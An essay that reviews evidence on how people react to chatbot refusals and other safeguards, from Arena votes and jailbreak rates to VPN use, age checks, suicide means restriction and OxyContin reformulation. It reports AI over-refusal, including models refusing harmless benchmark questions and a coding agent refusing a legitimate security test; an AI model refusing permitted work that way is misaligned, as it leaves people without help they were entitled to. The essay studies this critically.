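Users may stop writing to a chatbot because they are satisfied, bored or furious, so votes are a better guide to what they think of its responses. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons to measure how often each kind of response won.

| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
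| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal because the model was unable to help | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

A refusal on ethical grounds won 4% of the time when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Ties were common partly because both models sometimes refused.

Some of this penalty is inevitable, because the person voting is the one who asked and naturally prefers an answer to a refusal. Votes don't reflect the ex-wife's interests. The website also shows the two responses side by side, so the user can see when another model answered, which must make a refusal look worse than it would on its own.

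Answers with an ethical caveat did as well as ordinary ones, so people seem to mind a missing answer much more than moralising. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals annoy people because they seem moralising, but if that were the main problem, answers with caveats should have lost votes too. The missing answer doesn't explain why ethical refusals did worse than technical ones, which also leave the user without an answer. Perhaps people resent being judged, or perhaps they ask for different things in the two cases, such as help with hacking in one and today's gold price, which an offline model can't provide, in the other.

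Experiments suggest the same. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied when an AI said it couldn't answer than when it made something up. That study wasn't about safety, but it suggests that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a refusal was right.

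Users were more forgiving when the request was clearly inappropriate. But Pasch found that many ethical refusals followed requests that moderation software had not flagged, such as dark humour or questions about cheating in video games. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since the software misses some inappropriate requests, but many look like over-refusal, where a chatbot refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

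Over-refusal used to be very common in some models. Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test, XSTest, with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, fully refused 38% of them. Using a much larger test, OR-Bench, Justin Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so some of their apparent safety came from refusing more requests overall.

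Newer models seem much better at telling the two apart. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model refused 0.07% of harmless requests in its tests, compared with 0.45% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier. Anthropic chose the test questions itself, and these percentages aren't comparable with the XSTest figure, because XSTest consists entirely of questions designed to make models err. Still, if over-refusal has fallen as much as such results suggest, fewer people now have an innocent reason to try a jailbreak, and a larger share of the remaining attempts should come from players, testers and people with bad intentions.

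### Creating the wish or revealing it

Someone who tries a jailbreak after a refusal may have wanted the forbidden answer all along, and the refusal only revealed how much. Or the refusal may have made them want the answer more, or want to beat the chatbot for its own sake. For hobbyists, the safeguard clearly creates the activity. An interviewee in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* defined red teaming as getting a model to do something that its creators did not want, which would be impossible if the creators allowed everything.

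For everyone else, the evidence is thin. Kireyev found jailbreak attempts in about 20% of the messages that followed a refusal and 6.5% of those that followed an answer. Refusals may not have caused all of this threefold difference, because the people in the two groups had asked for different things. Those refused had probably made riskier requests, and may have been more willing to try a jailbreak whatever the model said. The same problem affected another result in the paper. People refused by the model Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to write again than people it answered, but the gap fell to 3 points after adjusting for what they had asked.

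Refusals also drive away people who would have continued with something innocent, so a higher proportion of the remaining users are determined. By Kireyev's estimates, about 19 in every 100 refused users would have written again if the model had answered, compared with the 14 who did. If 6.5% of those 19 had tried a jailbreak, there would have been a little over one attempt per 100 conversations, compared with a little over two after a refusal. The apparent tripling is therefore less than a doubling per conversation, even before any adjustment for riskier requests.

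Comparing identical requests, some refused and some answered, would remove most of the remaining bias, and the data for this already exist. But it wouldn't settle the question, because people who got an answer have no reason to use a jailbreak to get it. The refused group could therefore jailbreak more even if refusal hadn't changed what anyone wanted.

A better study would include people who don't get an answer but aren't told that their request is prohibited. Suppose a company picked harmless requests that were close to breaking its rules, such as a request for a drawing of a scar, and randomly gave each user the drawing, a message that the service was temporarily unable to produce it, or a refusal on policy grounds. The last two groups would have the same unmet need. If both tried equally hard to get the drawing, their effort would reflect only how much they already wanted it. If the people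 who were refused on policy grounds tried harder, the prohibition itself would be increasing their effort, as the theory of reactance predicts. They might also try less hard, because a rule sounds more final than a temporary fault.

Using only harmless requests would avoid the main ethical difficulty, that a proper experiment on dangerous requests would have to answer some of them. The company would still mislead some users about a fault, so it should ask for their consent to take part in experiments and explain the deception afterwards. The results would also apply better to the woman with the scar than to the man with the email account, whose wish is stronger and whose request no company should grant at random.

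The researchers would have to follow people across conversations, since many seem to start again in a new one. They should also record what people stop asking for. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) treats the choice between a safe and a risky request as depending partly on the chance of a refusal. If that is right, some people never send the risky request because they expect a refusal, and conversation logs miss them.

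Following up with users some weeks later would be particularly useful. Someone who learns to get past a filter to get a medical drawing may do the same the next time a chatbot refuses, even if that refusal is correct. This would be a lasting harm of over-refusal, and it would not show up in votes or counts of abandoned conversations.

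## Do blocked users leave, or get the safeguard withdrawn?

A chatbot's logs can't show what users do after it refuses them and they close the window. The best evidence comes from cases where a government or company suddenly cut people off from something they used regularly, and researchers could compare them with people who still had it. Most of the studies are about pornography, and only one of these cases involved a chatbot.

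### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it used for training. The service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Until then, Italians could reach it only by hiding their location, usually with a virtual private network (VPN).

Many blocked users in Italy looked for ways around the country's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with the rest of the European Union. On the first working day after the ban, Italian Google searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale where 100 is the period's peak. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of one part of Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9%, while ordinary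 use of Tor hardly changed.

Searches are a poor measure of how many people got round the ban. A person needs to look for a VPN only once, so the later fall in searches could mean that Italians had lost interest or that they had found one. However, *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, found that searches for "VPN" stayed above normal until the ban ended and then dropped back, so ChatGPT was likely the reason for the extra searches.

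The effect on people's work is much less clear. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked over 8,000 GitHub users and found that Italians released about half as many finished versions of software in the first two working days after the ban. They suggested that programmers spent the time finding a way round it. But the drop appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their output showed no clear change.

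*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced that paper, came to a different conclusion. It followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before and after the ban, and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer problems in their code. *Beyond Code* found an 8.7% fall in productivity just after the ban.

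These estimates depend heavily on what the researchers counted and whose work they followed, so none reliably measures the losses the ban caused. Programmers also had less need than other people to get around the ban, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy.

The authority wanted to prevent the misuse of personal data. An Italian who used ChatGPT through a VPN gave OpenAI much the same data as before, so the ban failed to protect that person but created no new danger, unless the VPN company was careless with data. The jump in searches shows that some people wanted to avoid the ban, but not that the ban left anyone worse off.

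### A hundred hours on adult websites

American age-verification laws provide better data. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, for example by asking for government ID, and 24 other states later passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, mostly responded by blocking everyone in those states, including adults. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. A blocked Pornhub visitor was therefore in a similar position to someone whose chatbot refuses a request that other chatbots would answer.

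In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google searches to study how people responded to age-verification laws. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that didn't, chosen to match its earlier search pattern. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were 51% lower than expected. Searches for the main site that did not comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

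Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) registered their plan for *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* in advance, which kept them from choosing a method that gave the answer they wanted. They also repeated the analysis with many different methods. An earlier version of the paper reported 3,200 estimates that were consistent with their predictions.

But the percentages have different starting points. A 48% increase in searches for a small site may be a far smaller number than a 51% decrease for a large one, so we can't use the percentages to work out what share of people moved. Google's figures also don't include people's ages, which is a serious limitation when studying laws about children. And because Google judges location by internet address, someone in Texas who uses a VPN can appear to be searching from another state, so some of the people who seemed to have given up on Pornhub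 may have been visiting it as usual.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided these problems by following individuals. The market-research company Comscore records the browsing of a panel of about 550,000 American adults who have installed its tracking software, and it knows which part of the country they live in even when they use a VPN. Brown and colleagues compared panel members in states where sites had restricted access with those in other states. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites before the restrictions, this is what happened:

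| Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, by VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The restrictions could affect only the 50 hours that people had spent on complying sites. Of those, 60% continued through circumvention, 20% moved elsewhere and 20% ended. Evans's *f* would be about −0.8 if the laws had aimed to stop everyone from watching pornography, but they allow adults to watch it. The 30 hours that continued by VPN therefore mostly reflect adults avoiding an inconvenience, rather than a harm that the laws failed to prevent.

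Comscore's data don't cover private browsing, where many people presumably watch pornography, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers. Brown and colleagues also had no data on children. They argue that people aged 18 to 24 are a useful guide to teenagers, who may be about as good at using a VPN, but a fifteen-year-old has less money and may have parents who check the phone.

People often worry that restrictions drive users somewhere worse. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to obscure sites outside the top 25, but Madio, Mitchell and colleagues found a different result in an earlier case. After Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments, Pornhub's owner removed all its unverified videos overnight, about 80% of the total. Its sites lost between 37% and 51% of their visits. Other sites slowly picked up these visits, probably all of them within about six months. Many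 went to very unregulated sites that often carried pirated videos or malicious software.

One likely reason for the difference is that a VPN gets people past a block on their state but can't bring back a deleted video, so anyone who wanted one of those videos had to look elsewhere. Timing may matter too, since Brown and colleagues checked that the effects lasted several weeks, and the earlier move took months.

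A chatbot's refusal is more like the deleted videos in this respect. The man who wants to read his ex-wife's email can't get around it by pretending to be in Canada. He has to persuade the chatbot or find another one, so a larger share of people may leave over refusals than over state blocks, and their departures may take longer to show up.

### Britain after the age checks

In July 2025 Britain began requiring sites to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and some other harmful material. Many people first responded by getting a VPN. Proton reported that hourly sign-ups for its VPN rose by more than 1,400%, according to TechRadar's *VPN demand skyrockets in the UK as age verification checks are enforced* (2025).

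That number is so large because it compares one company's busiest hours with an ordinary baseline. The number of people using VPN apps each day doubled to about 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November, so most of the increase had gone within four months. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) cites these figures from the communications regulator Ofcom, which got the data from Apptopia, a company that estimates app use (*Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*). Nobody knows how many of the new users were children.

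BMG surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the British government in May 2026. About a quarter had used a VPN, and their most common reason was privacy. Only 7% of all the children surveyed said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Of the children who had used a VPN, 43% said a parent paid for it. A count of VPN downloads would include all of these VPN users, as well as adults who didn't want to show their passport to a pornography site.

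Getting round age checks by other means was far more common. In the survey, 39% of children said they had got past at least one check, mostly on sites that only asked for a date of birth or a ticked box, methods that British regulators don't accept as effective. And 53% said they had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no check or an easy one. This is displacement, though the question covered much more than pornography, and children may exaggerate or hide what they do.

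Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) draws on records of children's browsing as well as their answers to questions. It describes a study that tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of those children went only to sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Ofcom thinks the children were often moving from site to site, looking for one they could get into.

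About 4% of the children visited sites that showed pornography without an age check. Five children who visited pornography sites were tracked both before and after the rules took effect. Together they made 122 visits to Pornhub before and eight after. But four of the five visited more sites than before, and a 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub went to 25. Five children are too few to show how common this is, and they were also older in the second period, but the boy is a clear example of a safeguard that worked on one site and led its user to others.

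Ofcom also looked at estimated traffic to 58 pornography sites. Visits fell sharply at the sites that introduced checks in July 2025. Traffic to 17 sites that never had checks was broadly stable overall, though ten of them gained visitors and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. So most of the visits lost by the checked sites did not move to these 17. The missing visitors might have stopped, used a VPN that hid them from the count or gone to sites outside the sample.

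More people may also be switching to sites without age checks as VPN use declines. Since January 2026, the number of sites with age checks among Britain's 100 most popular pornography sites has fallen steadily, because sites without checks have become more popular. Ofcom can take action against these sites. After it opened investigations into 88 adult sites, 73% of them added checks or blocked British visitors. An AI company has no such power over a competitor that its users switch to.

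None of these figures directly measures harm. In surveys of children aged 11 to 17, the share who remembered seeing harmful material online in the previous four weeks was 70% before the rules and 73% afterwards. That suggests the rules had little overall effect in their first few months, but the surveys cover social media as well as pornography, so they don't show whether the age checks on pornography sites helped. In BMG's survey, about half of the children who had got past a check said they saw something harmful afterwards. Some would have seen it even if the check had never existed.

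### The tags that Instagram banned

Instagram's attempt to hide material that encourages eating disorders is a better-known example of a safeguard that supposedly made things worse. In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for certain tags and added warnings to others. Users began to spell the tags differently.

In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that the new spellings became more elaborate over time and that posts using them drew 15 to 30% more participation and support. These posts also referred to self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than other posts about eating disorders. Georgia Tech also claimed in the title of its press release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), that the ban "Makes It Worse".

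The study had no comparable community where Instagram left the tags alone, so we can't tell from it what would have happened without the ban. The people most committed to an eating disorder would have had the strongest reason to learn the new spellings. If everyone else stopped posting or moved to recovery groups, the remaining posts would look more extreme on average even if no individual's posts had changed. Refusals can change the mix of a chatbot's remaining users in the same way.

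Users may have had reasons besides evading the ban for adopting the odd spellings. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), which examined over two million Instagram posts, found that newcomers drove the change in spelling. Those who adopted the more unusual spellings tended to stay in the community longer, and posts that used them got more likes. The spellings seem to have become a sign of belonging, much as jailbreaks did among the people who first shared them. A ban can help create such a group by giving its members a secret, but groups of teenagers also invent private language without a ban.

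*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) found that TikTok videos with terms meant to evade moderation had more negative descriptions than other videos. It also found that the eating disorder material was positive overall, and suggested that TikTok's blocking of some tags might be one reason. A ban could therefore have made the hidden posts worse on average while reducing how much harmful material most people saw. To find out, a researcher would need to count how many people saw harmful posts before and after the ban, including people who never looked for them.

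### Teenagers, employees and pupils

There is plenty of evidence that users of AI products have alternatives, but very little on how many have switched to one because of a safeguard.

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, made one of the strictest changes. In October 2025, while parents were suing it over harm to their children, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. It first limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the limit. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users. It went ahead even though its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch that earlier protections had already driven away much of its teenage audience and that he expected more to leave.

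There seem to be no public figures on where those teenagers went. They had many alternatives. In a survey by the American charity Common Sense Media a few months earlier, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, counting general chatbots used for company. A fifteen-year-old who moved to the teenage version of ChatGPT might be safer than before. One who moved to an app with no age checks and no response to talk of suicide would be in more danger, and one who started messaging friends would count as a success. We can't tell these outcomes apart from the total number who left Character.AI.

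Employees often use AI that their employers haven't approved. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy. In a Microsoft survey published the same year, 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week. Microsoft sells AI tools that employers could approve instead, so it has an interest in making the figure look alarming.

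Not all of these employees were trying to avoid a safeguard. In Microsoft's survey, the most common explanation was that people were used to the same tools at home, and more than a quarter said their employer didn't provide an alternative, so they had no approved tool to leave. Using these tools can still create risk, mostly for the employer. Samsung banned chatbots from its devices in 2023 after engineers put confidential code into ChatGPT. If an engineer had then done the same thing on a personal phone, Samsung would have faced the same risk, with no record of what had happened.

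Schools face a similar difficulty because they can control their own laptops but not the phones pupils use for homework. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. In September 2026, New York banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils ("AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?", Education Week, September 2026).

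It is too early to know what these bans have done. AI use on school networks will almost certainly fall, but that figure alone would be misleading. A good study would compare pupils in New York with similar pupils in nearby districts, measuring what they learned and how much they used AI at home and at school. A pupil who now writes essays in class without help may benefit from the ban even if she still asks a chatbot about her homework.

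### What a leaver gives up

Some people who leave a chatbot go to open-weight models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj identified 8,608 repositories of models altered to refuse less. Many hold repackaged copies of the same model, so the number of distinct models is smaller. The count is also a poor measure of how many people use these models, since one person can download a dozen and never open them again.

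Users now lose less capability by switching to an open-weight model than they used to. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one was about six months behind. In "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", Epoch AI (October 2026) found a somewhat larger gap in cybersecurity than the three months Raschka calculated overall for Kimi.

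Ruth, the programmer whose coding agent refused to test a client's login page, could therefore switch to a model about as good at security work as the best closed models were in the spring. The lag would matter if she were hunting for unknown flaws in an operating system, but it hardly matters for a small shop's website. The man who wants his ex-wife's email probably gives up even less by switching, because he doesn't need anything near the best model.

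The comparisons use the strongest open-weight models as their makers released them. An altered version may be worse, since changing a model to refuse less can damage its other abilities. The largest models also need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent access from a company, which might add its own filters. Someone who wants to run a model privately must use a smaller one, which has a longer lag. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this lag was about a year or less for models that run on a good gaming computer.

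For many people, the inconvenience of switching is probably a bigger obstacle than the lag. They have to find and set up another product, and they lose their saved conversations and whatever the old one had stored about their work. Another mainstream chatbot takes almost no setup, though, and many users already have accounts with several and can paste a refused request into another window in seconds.

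People who leave can also lose safeguards they never objected to. When Ruth moves one task to an open-weight model, she may lose the automatic check that stopped her old agent from deleting files. If she goes back to the old agent for everything else, she loses the check only for that task. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether people move a single request or all of their work. Data on cancelled subscriptions would miss most people who move a single request.

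### Replika gives some of it back

Users who stay can complain, as drivers did about the seat belt interlock. AI companies can respond much faster than Congress, and they can give in to some customers but not others.

In February 2023, Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role play. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children. Many users were in relationships with their companions, some for years, and described the change as if somebody they loved had turned cold. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services.

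In late March the company restored erotic role play, but only for people who had joined before February 1. Under Brehm's theory of reactance this was a shrewd compromise, because new customers had never had this freedom. It also made business sense, because the old customers were the ones threatening to cancel.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard studied the episode and found that users felt their companion was no longer the same one. Users who felt this way tended to mourn the companion and value the "new" one less. The evidence from the time comes from online posts, which the most distressed users were probably the most likely to write. The posts are good evidence that the change hurt some people, but they can't show how many, or whether the restriction protected anyone else.

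Adults who complained got their companions back, but nobody on the forum argued for children, who were one reason for the Italian authority's order. In 2025 the authority fined Replika's owner €5 million and found that the app's age checks were still inadequate.

### ChatGPT's stricter model

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations to a model that answered more carefully. The announcement followed a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Later that month, users noticed ChatGPT switching models mid-conversation. People who had paid for access to GPT-4o, an older model that many found warmer, were especially angry. Some said that an ordinary mention of sadness triggered the switch.

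OpenAI kept the routing. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that it applied to individual messages and that users could find out which model was answering by asking ChatGPT. But in October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, and acknowledged that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions. The complaints are a likely reason, although OpenAI also said it now had better tools for handling serious cases.

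OpenAI reported that month that an updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in several kinds of sensitive conversation. This measured the model's answers, not their effect on users. It is unknown whether the routing prevented any suicides or drove lonely people to a product with weaker safeguards. Complaints will make this kind of safeguard look worse than it is, because users it helped might never have realised that another model had taken over, while those switched for no good reason could see what had gone wrong.

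The number of angry posts is also a bad guide to how many users share the anger. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. That figure somewhat understates demand for GPT-4o, since people on the free version couldn't choose it. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% is several hundred thousand people, enough to write a great many angry posts.

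In the same October statement, Altman promised that verified adults could have erotic conversations from December. OpenAI then moved this "adult mode" to early 2026, saying it wanted to improve how it estimated users' ages first, and postponed it again in March. The company had publicly agreed with the complaint and still did not deliver on time. Opening the product to adults depended on keeping children out, and mistaking a thirteen-year-old for an adult would have harmed OpenAI far more than another few months of complaints from adults.

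### An unconfirmed case at Google

Google's Gemini app may have faced a similar backlash in August 2026. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes users who said an update had made the app refuse ordinary fiction and even a question about formatting a document. It also reports that the app's average rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

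The AI Downside is an anonymous blog, and the dates in its article are inconsistent. The article is dated September 8 but cites a forum post from September 9, which it elsewhere dates to August 9. Without confirmation from Google or an established news organisation, the change to the filters is best treated as a user report. The drop in the rating, if it happened, shows that some customers disliked the new version, but they may have disliked it for reasons other than the filters.

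It is also unclear whether Google loosened the filters in response to the complaints. According to the blog, the update's release notes mentioned only model improvements. If Google later loosened the filters with as little notice, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the complaints were the reason.

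## Does a safeguard that can be beaten still protect anyone?

A safeguard can still protect people when some users get round it, though people often conclude that it is then pointless. The seat belt interlock roughly doubled belt use even though a third of owners disabled it. A safeguard's value depends on how much harm remains after some people have given up, some have found a way past it and some have gone elsewhere. Researchers on suicide and crime have argued about this for decades, because it is natural to suppose that someone who really wants to die, or to steal, will find another way.

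### Britain's gas supply

British homes once used coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. In the early 1960s it accounted for about four in ten suicides in England and Wales. From 1958 the industry gradually changed to gas with much less carbon monoxide. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, and argued that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such changes.

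People could not put the poison back into the gas, but they could still choose another method, so this is a test of displacement. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons, including similar changes to the gas supply in other countries. The table gives some of its figures as percentages of all suicides at the start of each period.

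| | Gas suicides | Other suicides | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −36% | +3% | −33% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −44% | +34% | −10% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | −8% | −10% | −18% |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | −11% | +23% | +12% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −21% | +52% | +31% |

In England and Wales, total suicides fell by nearly as much as gas suicides did. In the Netherlands and West Germany the total rose, but switching methods can't be the only reason. Even if every Dutch person who would have used gas had died by another method, the total would only have stayed the same. Other suicides there rose by two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell, so something else was also increasing them. Clarke and Mayhew conclude in *Crime as Opportunity* that other suicides happened to be rising at the same time in Scotland and the Netherlands,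 which hid the benefit of the safer gas.

That conclusion is less secure for Scotland, where the rise was small enough for switching to explain all of it. For England, another study in the review found that other suicides were 28% more common after the change. If switching caused all of that rise, it cancelled about 40% of the benefit. Leonard Evans's *f*, which is −1 when people's reactions cancel the whole benefit, would then be about −0.4, compared with −0.1 on the figures in the table. Some people probably did switch, but even on this pessimistic assumption, most of the benefit remained.

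*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* gives two reasons why blocking one method can save lives. Suicidal crises are usually short, so a delay may be enough for the danger to pass. And if the restricted method was very lethal, people who switch are more likely to survive.

Sri Lanka's bans on dangerous pesticides are further evidence that a safeguard can protect people even if it can be beaten. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, and all suicides fell by almost as much, from 18.3 to 14.3. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found some switching to another method after earlier restrictions, but the increase in suicides by that method was small compared with the fall in poisonings.

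### Smaller packs and bridge barriers

In 1998 the British government limited how many paracetamol tablets a shop could sell in one pack. A determined buyer can easily get round such a limit, so it resembles a chatbot's filter more than the change of gas did. According to *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, the government also limited aspirin so that people would not switch to it.

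Paracetamol deaths in England and Wales fell from an average of 212 a year before the rules to 154 afterwards. But the researchers who reported this drop found little evidence that the rules had caused it, according to *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007). Deaths from other medicines and poisons were falling too. Lim and colleagues cite a later study, with data to 2009, that put the reduction in paracetamol suicides at 43%. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that the benefits did not appear in Scotland. The smaller packs probably saved some lives, but they are much weaker evidence than the gas.

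The results for bridge barriers are clearer. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that the four more reliable reviews of barriers at bridges and other high places all concluded that they reduced suicides there. The reductions were generally large, between 53% and 89%. Researchers can't assign barriers to bridges at random, and cities tend to build them where deaths have recently been high, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. However, *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* reports that suicides at a bridge in Auckland rose fivefold after a barrier was removed, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

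People might still go to another bridge. After a barrier went up in Washington, researchers found no significant increase in deaths at a neighbouring bridge. *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention* cites an analysis of barriers in five countries that found some movement to nearby bridges but fewer bridge deaths overall. These studies would probably miss people who switched to a different method at home, because any one bridge accounts for a tiny share of a region's deaths.

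### Crime that moves round the corner

Criminologists have looked for displacement more systematically than anyone else. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures against particular crimes, such as better locks. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime fell somewhere the measure did not cover, perhaps because a burglar who doesn't know which houses have the new locks avoids the whole street.

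The 26% is a share of observations, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when crime moves, the amount that moves tends to be smaller than the amount prevented. Its *Appendix A* recommends treating the percentages as a general guide, since the reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement.

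Even with that caution, the review is strong evidence against assuming that blocked crime always reappears. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a burglar who finds a street well protected has to learn another one, whereas a fraudster only has to paste a refused request into a different chatbot.

### A painkiller that was harder to misuse

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. Many Americans misused the original pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was much harder to misuse this way. Some users found ways to defeat the new pill, but these took so much effort that most people probably didn't bother. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%, so the new pill was a success if judged only by how many people beat it.

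In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before the new pill came out in 2010, heroin deaths were at nearly the same level in both groups and followed the same trend. Afterwards, they rose much faster where misuse had been common. Nationally, the heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013, and they estimate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill. That would make the pill responsible for up to 80% of the increase. They found no fall in total overdose deaths, though the estimate was imprecise.

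In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found in monthly data that heroin deaths began to rise in September 2010, one month after OxyContin was reformulated. Deaths rose most in states where people already had more access to both heroin and oxycodone. They estimate that one more person died from heroin for every opioid death the new pill prevented, which would make *f* equal to −1. They compare this with Peltzman's result for car safety, but the mechanism is different, because these users stopped using the safer product instead of taking more risks with it.

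Only a minority need to switch for this to happen. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes. About a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin. That is fewer than one in four of the whole group, but heroin is much more likely to kill.

Later effects may have been worse. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, estimate that the change raised the overdose death rate by 14% in 2013 and more than doubled it by 2017. They argue that the new customers enlarged the illegal market, and dealers then began mixing in fentanyl, a far stronger opioid. The fentanyl also reached cocaine users, some of whom may never have taken OxyContin. The exact size of the 2017 increase is doubtful because it depends on estimating what would have happened in a country with no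 OxyContin misuse, and every state had some.

Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute the link between the reformulation and heroin deaths. They used newly released sales records that separated OxyContin from generic oxycodone, which remained easy to misuse. OxyContin made up only about a fifth of the oxycodone sold, measured by strength. In metropolitan areas with a lot of OxyContin misuse, generic pills replaced about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose where generic oxycodone had been common, but how common OxyContin had been did not predict the rise. When Zhang and Guth left generic pills out of the analysis, they got the same result as the earlier studies.

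This objection is serious but not decisive. Alpert and colleagues accounted for painkiller misuse in general and still found that OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths. The researchers disagree about which drug people switched to and whether the new pill made things worse, but none found that it reduced overdose deaths overall.

### Why the results differ

The biggest difference between OxyContin and coal gas is probably that addiction lasts, while a suicidal crisis often passes. This difference also affects which overdoses a single safeguard is likely to prevent. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports smaller packs to limit impulsive overdoses but describes them as unlikely to stop repeated ones.

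Chatbot users vary in the same way. Someone who asks about suicide during one terrible night may be safer after a refusal, even though the information exists elsewhere. A person who makes a living from fraud will still want help tomorrow. A refusal may be enough to stop the man who asked how to get into his ex-wife's email if he is only angry for an evening, but probably not if he has been obsessed for months.

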